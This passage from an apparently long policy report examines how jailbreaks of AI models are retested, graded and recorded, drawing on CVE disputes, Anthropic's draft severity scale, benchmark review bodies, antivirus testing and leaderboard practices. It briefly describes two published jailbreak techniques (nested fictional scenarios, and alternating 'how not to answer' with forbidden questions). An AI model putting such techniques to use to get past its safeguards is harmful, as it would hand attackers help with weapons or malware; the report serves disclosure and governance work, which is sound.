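If all 60 private prompts fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of prompts from that recipe would work, but a patient attacker could still find one that does. The private set is good for only one test, because the provider can read the prompts once they reach its servers. Checking later whether the provider has quietly loosened the filter requires a new set from the same recipe.

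The evaluator could also abuse the retest by presenting new attacks as variants, which would make any repair look narrow. The evaluator should therefore give a coordinator a dated copy of the recipe and both sets of prompts before contacting the provider. If the provider complains that the private prompts used a different method, the coordinator can compare the two sets without publishing either.

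## Who grades a flaw and keeps its record

After a retest, somebody has to record whether the flaw was real, how serious it was and whether the repair worked. Software vendors often write these records for their own products, but other organisations can publish a record that a vendor refuses to write. AI has no established catalogue of jailbreaks, and Anthropic has drafted the most detailed scale for grading them.

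### Vendors as record keepers

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, so that people can tell which flaw a report refers to. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs its secretariat. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers and write the entries. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 CNAs in mid-2025. Many are vendors that cover their own products, and others are researchers, coordinators or bounty companies.

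The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. Anyone who wants an entry must first ask the CNA whose remit fits best, which is often the vendor. If the vendor won't write one, the next step depends on the case:

- **The flaw is already public.** If the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root tells another CNA to write the entry.
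- **The flaw is not public, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability.** The person who asked for the entry must open a formal dispute.
- **The flaw is not public, and the vendor accepts it but doesn't want an entry.** The person can ask a CNA of last resort, such as the one MITRE runs, to write it.

A vendor can still gain time on an unpublished flaw. In minutes from January, the CVE Board (2026) clarified that the 72 hours start when somebody determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. But the catalogue's rules don't let the vendor control what the researcher publishes elsewhere.

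The rules favour including a flaw. If a vendor accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no rule requires them to accept a vendor's denial. A CNA that can't decide should assign a number. Under the August revision, a vendor that takes requests only under terms that restrict publication of the entry loses its right to the first chance to assign a number. Similar confidentiality terms trouble jailbreak researchers.

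However, most jailbreaks would probably not qualify for the catalogue. CNAs may not refuse an entry solely because the product uses AI, but the rules advise them not to count a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. A safety classifier is an imperfect detector, so a prompt that gets past one would usually not qualify, though a bug that switched the classifier off for some users might.

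### Disputes and the "disputed" tag

Anyone may dispute an entry. The CVE Program's first dispute policy (2022) gave a CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. The losing side could appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root, and finally to a council of Roots, which could decline the case. A revised policy has applied since July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. In January 2026, CVE Board members complained that disputes were still handled largely by email, which made a case's history hard to follow.

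If neither side can prove its point, the entry can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag. The tag must come with an explanation, and members of the CVE Program must show both when they display the entry. The tag can remain indefinitely, according to the podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. The CVE Board has discussed whether a panel should rule on permanent disputes, but some participants thought it was better for readers to see both views.

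In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), board member Tod Beardsley counted the disputes. Of 40,480 entries numbered for 2025, 120 carried the tag in early January 2026, and 18 others had been withdrawn after a dispute. For 2024, 105 carried the tag and 82 had been withdrawn. Withdrawal was the less common outcome in both years, though its share varied a lot. The counts leave out disputes that ended with a corrected entry and no tag. Beardsley acknowledges that disputes may be rare because the process is too much trouble for most people.

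### The curl entry that nobody checked

On 22 August 2023 an anonymous person filed CVE-2020-19909, an entry about curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. The project had looked at the bug in July 2019, decided it was not a security problem, and fixed it within two days, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). It released the fix in September 2019. The project learned about the entry three days after it appeared, from a message to its mailing list, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

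The project asked MITRE to withdraw the entry. MITRE refused because the bug was a real programming error that could make curl retry a connection far more often than the user had asked, which might overload a server. MITRE did tag the entry "disputed" and add a note describing the different views.

Analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores to CVE entries, were more willing to reconsider and lowered the score to 3.3 out of 10, according to Stenberg's blog. He complains in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that they supported their reasoning with Reddit discussions in which, as far as he knew, no core curl developer had taken part.

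This is a good argument for notifying vendors and letting them check the facts. The filer could have learned from one email to the project that a fix had been available for almost four years. The same argument is weaker support for a veto, because MITRE and curl agreed that the bug had existed but disagreed about whether it counted as a security flaw.

Stenberg (2023) wrote that several people had told him the only effective defence was for curl to become a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own product. Curl has since become one, but a CNA does not control how others grade its flaws. In December 2024 the project announced CVE-2024-11053 and rated its severity "low". In *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, Stenberg (2024) describes how, within days, the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 9.1 out of 10 and news sites reported a critical flaw in curl.

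### When the vendor says no

The CVE Board's January minutes describe a case in which a vendor could have kept a flaw out of the catalogue if it had held a veto. The vendor, itself a CNA, did not at first regard a researcher's report as a vulnerability. Another CNA opened a dispute on the researcher's behalf, MITRE put the two organisations in touch, and the second CNA eventually published the entry. The minutes do not name the companies, so outsiders can't judge which was right.

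An appeal can also end in the vendor's favor. The curl project refused a researcher's request for a CVE entry for a bug, and the researcher took the dispute to MITRE. MITRE asked the project for its reasons more than once before agreeing on 24 June 2026 that the bug was not a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's post *a CVE dispute*. He found the repeated questions tiresome, but they come with letting vendors refuse entries for their own products.

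MITRE says that disputes arise more often after an entry appears than before, sometimes because the vendor had no process for handling security reports. Many AI providers would also start without such a process, since more than a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for reporting a flaw.

### Do vendors give their own flaws lower scores?

The usual severity score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. In the version Zhang and colleagues studied, the grader answers eight questions, such as how hard the attack is and whether the victim has to do anything, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

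Zhang and colleagues compared 44,180 flaws that both a CNA and the NVD had scored. Of the 266 CNAs, 194 (73 per cent) answered one or more of the eight questions differently from the NVD for at least half of their flaws in the comparison. Vendors were more likely than other CNAs to disagree with the NVD.

The direction of the disagreement matters more here, and the study is less clear about it. Zhang and colleagues write that vendors who disagree with the NVD tend to score flaws about 1.2 points higher, which would be surprising if vendors wanted to play them down. But the 1.2 is a regression coefficient that compares vendors with other CNAs. Before accounting for the type of CNA, the same model predicts a score about 1.5 points below the NVD's. The sum puts a typical vendor about 0.3 points below the NVD, apart from small adjustments for factors such as description length. On that reading,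 vendors score close to the NVD on average, and the study does not show that they inflate or deflate their scores by much.

Some disagreements are legitimate. NVD analysts told the team that they may assume the worst case when a description leaves out key information that the vendor may have. A company that ships someone else's software can also have good reason to score a flaw lower if its own version has an extra protection on by default.

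The same grader may also score seemingly identical flaws differently. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws that shared a description, type of weakness and affected product. Microsoft gave differing scores within 75 of the groups, and the NVD did so within 62. The descriptions often come from templates, so some of these flaws may really have differed in severity. Still, Microsoft, a vendor, and the NVD, a neutral body, both scored inconsistently, which suggests that bias is only part of the problem.

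A larger gap is that the comparison covers only flaws that have an entry and two scores. A vendor that wants to hide a flaw would do better to refuse it an entry.

### A jailbreak record with one reply

CERT/CC, the coordinator that publishes with or without a vendor's agreement, released a public record of two jailbreaks on 25 April 2025 in note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The first jailbreak places one fictional scenario inside another. The second asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. The note lists services from eight companies as affected by the first jailbreak, and from all but Meta as affected by the second.

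| Provider | CERT/CC's notice | Status for the first jailbreak | Provider's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | Not affected | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | Unknown | None |
| X (now SpaceXAI) | 8 April | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Every provider in the list has the status "unknown" for the second jailbreak. Microsoft's Copilot is named as an affected service, but Microsoft has no entry in the list.

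DeepSeek's reply shows how a provider can deny a flaw while conceding most of the facts. The company called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. The CERT/CC page lists DeepSeek's status as "not affected", although elsewhere the same page names the company as affected. Much of DeepSeek's statement is about a narrower question, whether the model had leaked its internal instructions.

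CERT/CC's record of the jailbreak gives no model versions, test dates or success rates, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular version was vulnerable. CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the page includes only DeepSeek's statement. Other companies may have replied privately, but readers cannot tell which ones changed their services.

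Even so, the note lists when CERT/CC told each company and which ones gave no public answer, which a provider's own record might leave out. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had 50 days' notice, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, and CERT/CC published the note without a public answer from them. X had only 17 days, so its silence tells us less.

CERT/CC also calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", while warning that attackers could use them to get help with weapons and malware. It doesn't explain how it reached that grade.

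### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the Fable dispute, Anthropic drafted a scale that would make that reasoning explicit for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026).

Anthropic's scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader works in three steps:

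1. Score the *capability gain*, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, the grade is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
2. Score the other three axes, *breadth* (how many tasks the technique works on), *ease of weaponization* (how little work an attack then takes) and *discoverability* (how easily an attacker can obtain the technique), and add up all four. The total gives a provisional level.
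3. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. For instance, the jailbreak may have revealed one extremely dangerous flaw, or the provider may have no quick way to block it. The grader may not go below the provisional level.

The floor in the third step is useful because it prevents a provider from accepting the four scores and then arguing that special circumstances make a "high" jailbreak "medium". But the floor is only as reliable as the scores it is based on, so a provider that wants a lower grade will dispute those. The floor also applies only to a single assessment. As the Log4Shell example showed, the same jailbreak can get a lower grade later, when other tools have caught up.

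**The choice of comparison can decide the grade.** GPT-5.5 found the same flaws that Claude Fable 5 found under Amazon's jailbreak. Measured against GPT-5.5, the jailbreak therefore adds almost no capability and would be graded merely informational. A grader who compared Fable only with ordinary scanning software might find a real gain, as might one who tried the technique on harder tasks that GPT-5.5 can't do.

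Capability gain is still worth measuring, because a jailbreak that produces what any attacker can already get does little harm. But a zero on this measure overrides the rest of the grade. If jailbroken models count as available tools, two providers with weak safeguards could each point to the other's model, and both jailbreaks would score zero. Neither company would then appear to have a serious problem, even though fixing only one model would leave the same help available from the other. The grader should therefore choose the comparison tools before seeing their results and name them in the published grade.

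**Publishing the technique can raise the grade.** A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Suppose a private jailbreak scores 2 on each of the other three axes, for a total of 6. Once the researcher publishes the method, the total rises by the full discoverability score, which may move the jailbreak up a level even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

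Giving a jailbreak a higher grade once it is published is a reasonable measure of present danger, since more people can then use it. But it also gives the provider an argument for silence, because it can tell the researcher that publication would turn a medium jailbreak into a high one. The grade is also lowest during an embargo, when the provider most needs a reason to hurry. And because a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" is supposed to get full marks, the grader has to choose whether to treat a simple trick known to one discreet researcher as public or secret.

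If a flaw's grade depends partly on how easily others can discover it, keeping the flaw secret lowers the grade. Giving two grades would avoid most of this problem, one for the technique as it stands and one for what would happen if it became public. Secrecy would not lower the second grade. Publishing the conclusion without the working method should also raise discoverability much less than posting the prompt.

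### CNAS's axes and the choice of grader

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June, shortly before Anthropic released its draft. They overlap heavily:

| What the grader assesses | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get or repeat it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Work needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
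| Length of interaction | No separate axis | Depth, from one exchange to long tasks the model carries out by itself |

CNAS's version covers all kinds of harm, whereas Anthropic's covers only hacking. But CNAS's version has no scores for its four axes and no formula for combining them, so two officials could agree on all four and still reach different overall grades. It also keeps the two features that cause trouble in Anthropic's scale, because it treats unlocks as less severe when the capability is already available elsewhere and raises diffusion as a technique spreads. CNAS does at least distinguish between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt.

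The important difference between Anthropic's process and the CNAS proposal is who grades the jailbreak. Anthropic invites researchers to send jailbreaks to the company for its own review. CNAS would have the US testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each attack, try variants, and run it on other companies' models. The provider would then no longer choose what its model is compared with. The graders could still have an interest in the result, because officials who have already restricted a model have a reason to grade the jailbreak as serious.

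*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, is the fullest independent criticism of Anthropic's proposal. It argues that a scale owned by the companies being assessed will lack credibility, and that the four axes ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more on a model that can operate a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar limitation, and the newsletter reports that CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a method that considers the circumstances.

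Resilient Cyber favors developing the scale within OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so a move to OWASP would reduce the providers' influence without ending it. Anthropic has asked for criticism and still describes its scale as an early draft.

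### Facts and judgements in the record

Some of these disagreements would be easier to settle if record keepers listed a flaw's grade separately from the observations behind it. The provider could then get a wrong observation corrected and, as curl did, have its objection to a judgement recorded.

| Entry in the record | Fact | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Affected" | What the named version produced on the test date | Whether that output counts as a jailbreak |
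| Capability gain | What each comparison tool produced on the same task | Which tools make a fair comparison |
| Discoverability | Whether the technique is public, and since when | How easily an attacker would find a private one |
| Severity level | The four scores and the rule for adding them | The scores themselves, and any decision to raise the level |
| "Fixed" | Which prompts failed in the retest | Whether the repair is broad enough to deserve the word |
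| Provider's response | The date of the notice and the text of any reply | Whether the reply is convincing |

Readers can't separate the two columns when the record gives only "CJS-1". If it also lists the four scores, the comparison tools and the date, another grader can revise one disputed choice and see whether the level changes.

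## Review rules in benchmark and product-testing bodies

Organisations that run computer benchmarks have checked results for decades. Companies do much of the checking, but mostly of their rivals' results, so they have the opposite incentive from a provider reviewing a jailbreak claim about its own model. Antivirus testing is a closer match, because an outside lab tests other companies' products, sometimes when those companies would rather it didn't.

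### Three bodies where rivals check the results

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks of computer speed. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) does the same for database systems. MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware can train and run AI models. For all three, a company usually tests its own system and submits the result.

| | SPEC | TPC | MLPerf |
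|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before publication | A committee of members, with one or more assigned reviewers | A certified auditor or, for some benchmarks, a board of members | The other submitters |
| How long it takes | Usually two weeks | No fixed time for the audit; for its main class of benchmarks, at least 60 days for challenges after posting | 26 days from submission to publication in the 2022 rounds |
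| Who can object | Committee members | Any member | Any submitter; after publication, any MLCommons member |
| What happens to a result that fails | SPEC doesn't post it, or removes the scores if it is already public | TPC withdraws it; small deviations need a correction or an explanation | The submitter fixes it, moves it to a less strict division or withdraws it |
| Who has the last word | The board of directors, after a steering committee | The council of members | A vote of the submitters |

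Each body handles conflicts of interest differently. SPEC (2024) advises against choosing a main reviewer whose company supplied technology that affects the result, and adds more reviewers if there is no alternative. At TPC, a technical board of seven member representatives hears challenges, and they may vote even when their own company is involved. MLCommons accepts such conflicts on principle, and a 2024 version of its MLPerf rules relies on a "balance of interests" instead of avoiding them. Every submitter must review at least one competitor's work, each organisation gets one vote, and a random number generator can break a tie if no neutral official is available.

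This works because the companies have competing interests. A chip maker that submits an inflated score faces several rivals who would benefit from exposing it, and one biased vote among ten does little harm. When a provider reviews a jailbreak report about its own model, no other company looks for jailbreaks the evaluator missed. An evaluator who ranks several models could restore some balance by letting every provider comment on every result. But the evaluator would then have to either give companies working prompts for jailbreaking their rivals' models or leave them with too little evidence to check the counts.

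### Objections, deadlines and small errors

Under the MLPerf rules, a company that objects to a submission must name the lines of code at fault and the rule they break by the end of the first week. The submitter answers on the following Monday, and the committee aims to settle difficult cases by that Thursday. MLCommons tells reviewers to discuss problems with the submitter and not to argue over details in order to disqualify a competitor. A provider could submit corrections to a jailbreak report in the same way, identifying each statement it disputes and giving the evidence against it by a fixed date.

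At TPC, the challenger sends its objection to the company that submitted the result, which has seven days to reply unless both agree on longer. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the technical board hears both sides and makes a recommendation to the full council. The council must be able to vote by the second general meeting after the challenge. If it doesn't vote, TPC accepts the result (TPC, 2024). Delay therefore favours the published result, whereas a provider with a right of approval can block a report by not answering.

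Both bodies also tolerate small errors. The MLPerf committee may waive a correction that changes performance by less than 2 per cent and doesn't affect the competitors' ranking. TPC usually treats a difference of up to 2 per cent as minor, but a company can lose its result if it keeps breaking the same rule or breaks too many rules at once.

A similar limit would stop a provider from delaying a jailbreak report over trivial points, but it would need an exception for small corrections that bring an attack below a threshold such as FAR.AI's 75 per cent for universal jailbreaks.

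The bodies differ most in their rules on withdrawing results. MLPerf submitters receive a summary of everyone's results on the day they submit, and can withdraw some or all of their own until the third week of review. Only the submitters and the review committee see the withdrawn results. TPC also lets companies withdraw results, but it keeps a challenged result under review so that a company can't escape scrutiny by withdrawing it. If providers could withdraw from a jailbreak test after seeing the scores, the results for the weakest models would be the most likely to go unpublished.

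### TPC's rule for testing someone else's product

TPC has a special rule for companies that test a competitor's system, because such a tester "does not benefit from achieving the best possible result". That tester's position is much closer to a jailbreak evaluator's.

If the competitor gives permission, the ordinary rules apply. Without permission, a result on one of TPC's main benchmarks goes into a 60-day internal review before anyone can publicise it as an official result. Members can challenge it on the grounds that it breaks the benchmark's rules or that the tester did not make a good-faith effort to get the best performance from the product. Publication must wait until any challenge is resolved.

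The rule gives the competitor time and grounds to object, but no veto. The competitor's permission only lets the tester skip the wait. The technical board and the council decide any dispute, though the competitor may have a vote if it is a TPC member. TPC also requires the tester to go beyond literal compliance and show "a diligent, careful effort" to get good performance.

For jailbreaks, good faith would mean testing the model with the safeguards that an ordinary user would meet. FAR.AI could be challenged on this ground for using medium reasoning for some models and high for others, though the difference worked against the models that did best. The TPC standard suits database buyers, who want to know how fast a product can go. It would go too far for jailbreaks if it let a provider insist on its strictest configuration when most customers use a weaker one, because someone assessing a jailbreak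 wants to know how the product behaves in actual use.

Sixty days is also too long for a hosted AI model. Most of the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard had successors within about two weeks of the tests.

### Control over the name, not the number

These bodies can control the use of a benchmark's name, but they can't stop someone from running a test and publishing the result. In January 2021, TPC publicly objected to database results that Nvidia had published from a modified version of a TPC test. Chris Elford, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the test, said that Nvidia should have cleared its changes first, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). TPC lets people publish results from tests derived from its own if they add a notice that the numbers aren't comparable with official ones. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*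 similarly require anyone who uses an MLPerf benchmark without going through review to describe the result as unverified.

Labeling jailbreak claims as reviewed or unreviewed would be better than banning unreviewed ones. Evaluators could publish either kind, and readers could see which claims someone had checked. But readers might come to assume that unreviewed claims are wrong, which would give providers a reason to refuse to review claims they dislike. The label would therefore need to record whether the provider had a chance to respond, not whether it was satisfied.

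SPEC's rules for the CPU 2026 benchmark go further by letting any member request the raw files behind a publicly announced result. The tester must supply them within 10 working days, and they become public at once. The details stay public even if the tester decides not to post the result on SPEC's website. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and a rival discovers that it used 50 chips. The rival may then advertise its own score of 999 with 25 chips.

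If a result that SPEC has published breaks the rules, SPEC replaces the scores with "NC" (non-compliant) and gives the reason. The company can add an explanation of how it fixed the problem, but the committee must approve the wording. The page stays up, so readers can see that there was once a result and why it no longer counts.

In February 2024, SPEC attached a disclaimer to more than 2,600 results, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. SPEC had decided that an Intel compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, used advance knowledge of one benchmark to make it run faster. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC added the disclaimer as a note on each record.

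More than 2,600 affected results passed peer review and reached SPEC's website, even though rivals had every reason to look for the trick. A two-week check of the documents can catch a missing setting much more easily than an optimisation hidden inside a compiler. A provider that blocks only the prompts in an evaluator's report is also tuning its product to the test, so a retest needs new prompts.

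The other two bodies are more reluctant to reopen old results. MLCommons considers an objection after publication only if the correction would reduce performance by more than 5 per cent. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, and if they accept it, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a report that includes the submitter's response. After the review period, TPC can revoke a result only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with the product's price or availability, because it believes results don't stay relevant to buyers for long. That reason is less convincing for jailbreaks, because a claim that a model was secure may influence a government's policy after the model is no longer available.

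### Antivirus testing and the AMTSO standard

An antivirus lab buys or licenses products from many companies, attacks computers running them, and publishes how many attacks each product stopped. The companies may pay for the test, cooperate without paying, or object to it. Companies often argue afterwards that the lab used the wrong settings, a common complaint about jailbreak tests too.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both security companies and testing labs, adopted a standard for testing anti-malware products in 2018. The lab first notifies the companies and provides a test plan. Each company can become a "participant", which gives it certain rights in return for formal statements about its own conduct. If a company declines, the lab can still test its product, with the status "included". The standard sets two comment periods, the first mainly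 about the plan and the second about how the lab carried it out. AMTSO then publishes a report on whether the lab followed the standard.

Two of AMTSO's public listings show how this works in practice:

| | MRG Effitas, second quarter of 2026 | AppEsteem, 2024 series |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 May, six days before testing began | Not given here |
| Start of testing | 26 May | 2 January |
| Companies with participant status | 2 | 5 |
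| Other companies included | 6 | 19 |
| First comment period | 20 May to 24 August | 29 January to 5 February |
| Second comment period | 24 August to 1 September | 20–27 June and 25 November to 4 December |

In both tests, most companies did not have participant status. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) notes that these companies may still have dealt with the lab in other ways, so the low numbers don't mean that they ignored the tests, but they do show that a lab can test a product without the maker signing up. The lab had posted its plan publicly and notified a contact list, so a company couldn't stop the process by ignoring an email.

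Comment periods are less useful if they open after testing starts. In AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* (2024), the first comment period opened almost four weeks after the listed start of testing. That may have mattered little in a series that ran all year, but in a short test, such a delay would prevent a company from getting a wrong setting changed before the lab began.

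The standard fits jailbreak testing well because it gives the company notice and a chance to comment but leaves the conclusion to the lab. The compliance report also gives readers a public account of whether the lab followed its own procedure, which a private exchange of emails does not. But compliance is not evidence that the result is right, because a lab can follow the procedure and still choose unrepresentative attacks.

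Evaluators would need to withhold part of a jailbreak test plan before the test, because publishing all of it would let a provider strengthen its safeguards against the planned attacks for the test period. A provider could still spot a mistake in the setup from a plan that named only the model, the dates, the access route and the scoring rule.

AMTSO's independence is open to question because the companies being tested help write the rules. Anyone can suggest changes to the standard, which AMTSO reviews every six months, but that doesn't give outsiders a vote. One testing lab sued over the companies' influence.

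### The NSS Labs lawsuits

NSS Labs was a testing firm in Texas that published comparisons of security products. CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects companies' computers, hired NSS for private testing in 2016 and was unhappy with the work. NSS then included CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, in a public comparison that it planned to release at a large security conference in February 2017.

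CrowdStrike sued NSS in a federal court in Delaware on 10 February and asked for an emergency order to stop the report. It claimed that NSS had got access to Falcon through a reseller, in breach of the licence, after CrowdStrike refused to take part in the testing. It also said that the testing was incomplete and that NSS had run Falcon with its prevention features switched off.

To get such an order, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair. The judge refused the request on 13 February, and NSS released its report the next day with a poor rating for Falcon. The refusal settled only whether NSS could publish, so CrowdStrike could still argue that the result was wrong and seek damages.

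In September 2018, NSS filed its own antitrust suit in California against AMTSO and three security companies, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that the companies had used AMTSO to organise a boycott of labs that did not follow AMTSO's standard. It also objected to licence terms that barred customers from testing products without permission. AMTSO and the companies denied wrongdoing.

NSS and CrowdStrike settled their dispute confidentially in May 2019. NSS retracted its 2017 rating of Falcon and acknowledged that its testing was incomplete, that the product was not properly configured with prevention switched on, and that the results were inaccurate. In December 2019, NSS dropped its case against the remaining defendants, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

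The retraction supports giving companies a chance to check the facts. Before publication, CrowdStrike had raised the question of whether prevention was switched on, which is a factual question about settings. If NSS was wrong about this, an inaccurate rating stood for more than two years. But the retraction was part of a settlement whose terms are secret, and a small lab facing a wealthy opponent may sign a statement for reasons other than its accuracy. Outsiders could better judge the dispute if a neutral engineer had recorded Falcon's settings before the test began.

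The case is weaker support for a power to delay or stop reports. CrowdStrike's factual complaint turned out to have some merit, but any company's complaint might, and a judge with three days to decide could hardly have tested the product. CrowdStrike also had limited options because it wanted to stop the whole report. A rule requiring NSS to print the objection next to the rating would have warned readers immediately.

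### Licences that forbid publishing benchmarks

A company can also use its licence to claim control over test results before anyone has run a test. The best-known clause of this kind is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published a benchmark of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, reportedly phoned the university and demanded that it fire DeWitt. The university kept him, and Oracle began to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent.

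Other database companies, including Microsoft, adopted similar terms. A customer who broke them could lose the licence or be sued for breach of contract, so researchers began routinely reporting results for "DBMS A" and "DBMS B" without naming the products. Readers therefore couldn't use the results to choose a product.

Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, had terms that barred customers from publishing benchmark results or reviews without its consent. In 1999, it invoked those terms against a magazine that had printed an unfavourable review of one of the company's firewalls. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates in 2002.

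In January 2003, a New York court ordered Network Associates to stop using the wording of its restrictions on publishing benchmarks. The company had called the restrictions "rules and regulations", which the court thought could mislead customers into believing that they came from the government rather than a private contract. The court did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is invalid, so a company that plainly stated that the restriction was its own could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

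The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard, non-negotiated contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, including performance assessments. Because the Act protects individual customers, it may not help a testing company or an institute with a negotiated agreement. It also lets companies protect trade secrets.

Some later terms have replaced the ban with conditions. In its 2025 terms, Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude and other models, allowed customers to benchmark its services. Customers who published a benchmark had to include everything needed to repeat it and let Amazon test their own products in return. The disclosure requirement is sensible for server speed tests, but a jailbreak report that followed it would have to include the working prompts.

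The standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 left evaluators free to publish benchmark results but restricted jailbreak testing. OpenAI forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking to produce harmful output without the company's prior authorisation. Evaluators therefore needed permission to run such tests. If strictly enforced, such a term would give a provider more control than Oracle's clause, because Oracle's customers could at least run the tests and see the results themselves.

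A ban on unauthorised jailbreaking has an obvious use against people who really want help with a weapon. Providers have tolerated a great deal of such jailbreaking, but evaluators can't rely on that, because the terms would let a provider ignore many favourable tests and close the account of the one tester who found something embarrassing. The security researchers who faced lawsuits over planned talks ran a similar risk, except that a provider can act without going to court.

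### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have also gained advantages on public leaderboards without any right to edit them. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models using millions of these votes, and companies often quote their position when they release a model.

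In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests. They found that a few large companies had been able to test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The large companies also received more of the data from users' votes. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 models with public weights shared about 30 per cent.

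Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of the same model, and chance moves each measured score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 will be about 20 points above the true score on average, while a single entry would have an expected error of zero. In a small test of this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

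The Arena's operators replied that private testing was not secret, because they had published their policy in March 2024, and that any company could request such testing. They argued that a company which tests several versions and releases the one users like best is doing what the leaderboard is supposed to encourage. They also disputed some of the figures, such as the team's finding that training on Arena data could improve performance by up to 112 per cent. That gain was measured on a separate, fixed set of questions, not on the live ranking.

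The operators have a fair point that customers benefit when a company can choose the best version of its product, if the versions really differ. New votes after the release should also gradually correct a score that was high by luck. But a company usually gets the most publicity on launch day, before those votes have come in, and readers couldn't tell whether a score was the best of 27 or the only one. The critics also had a stake in the dispute, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

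There was also a simpler problem with Llama 4's ranking. Meta advertised second place for an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. When the operators added the public version, it ranked far lower.

After the Llama 4 episode, the operators published the disputed contests and tightened their policy to make companies state more clearly which version they were submitting. In response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they agreed to revise how often the site shows each model. They refused to publish the scores of private versions, saying the public can't use those models.

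That refusal is easier to defend for a ranking of helpful answers than for a security test. Trying 27 sets of safeguards before launch is good engineering, and the public doesn't need a score for each one. But if an outside evaluator tests all 27 and the provider cites only the best result, readers should know how many were tested, because weak safeguards could look strong by luck in one of 27 tests.

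### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the project.

OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of the questions and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

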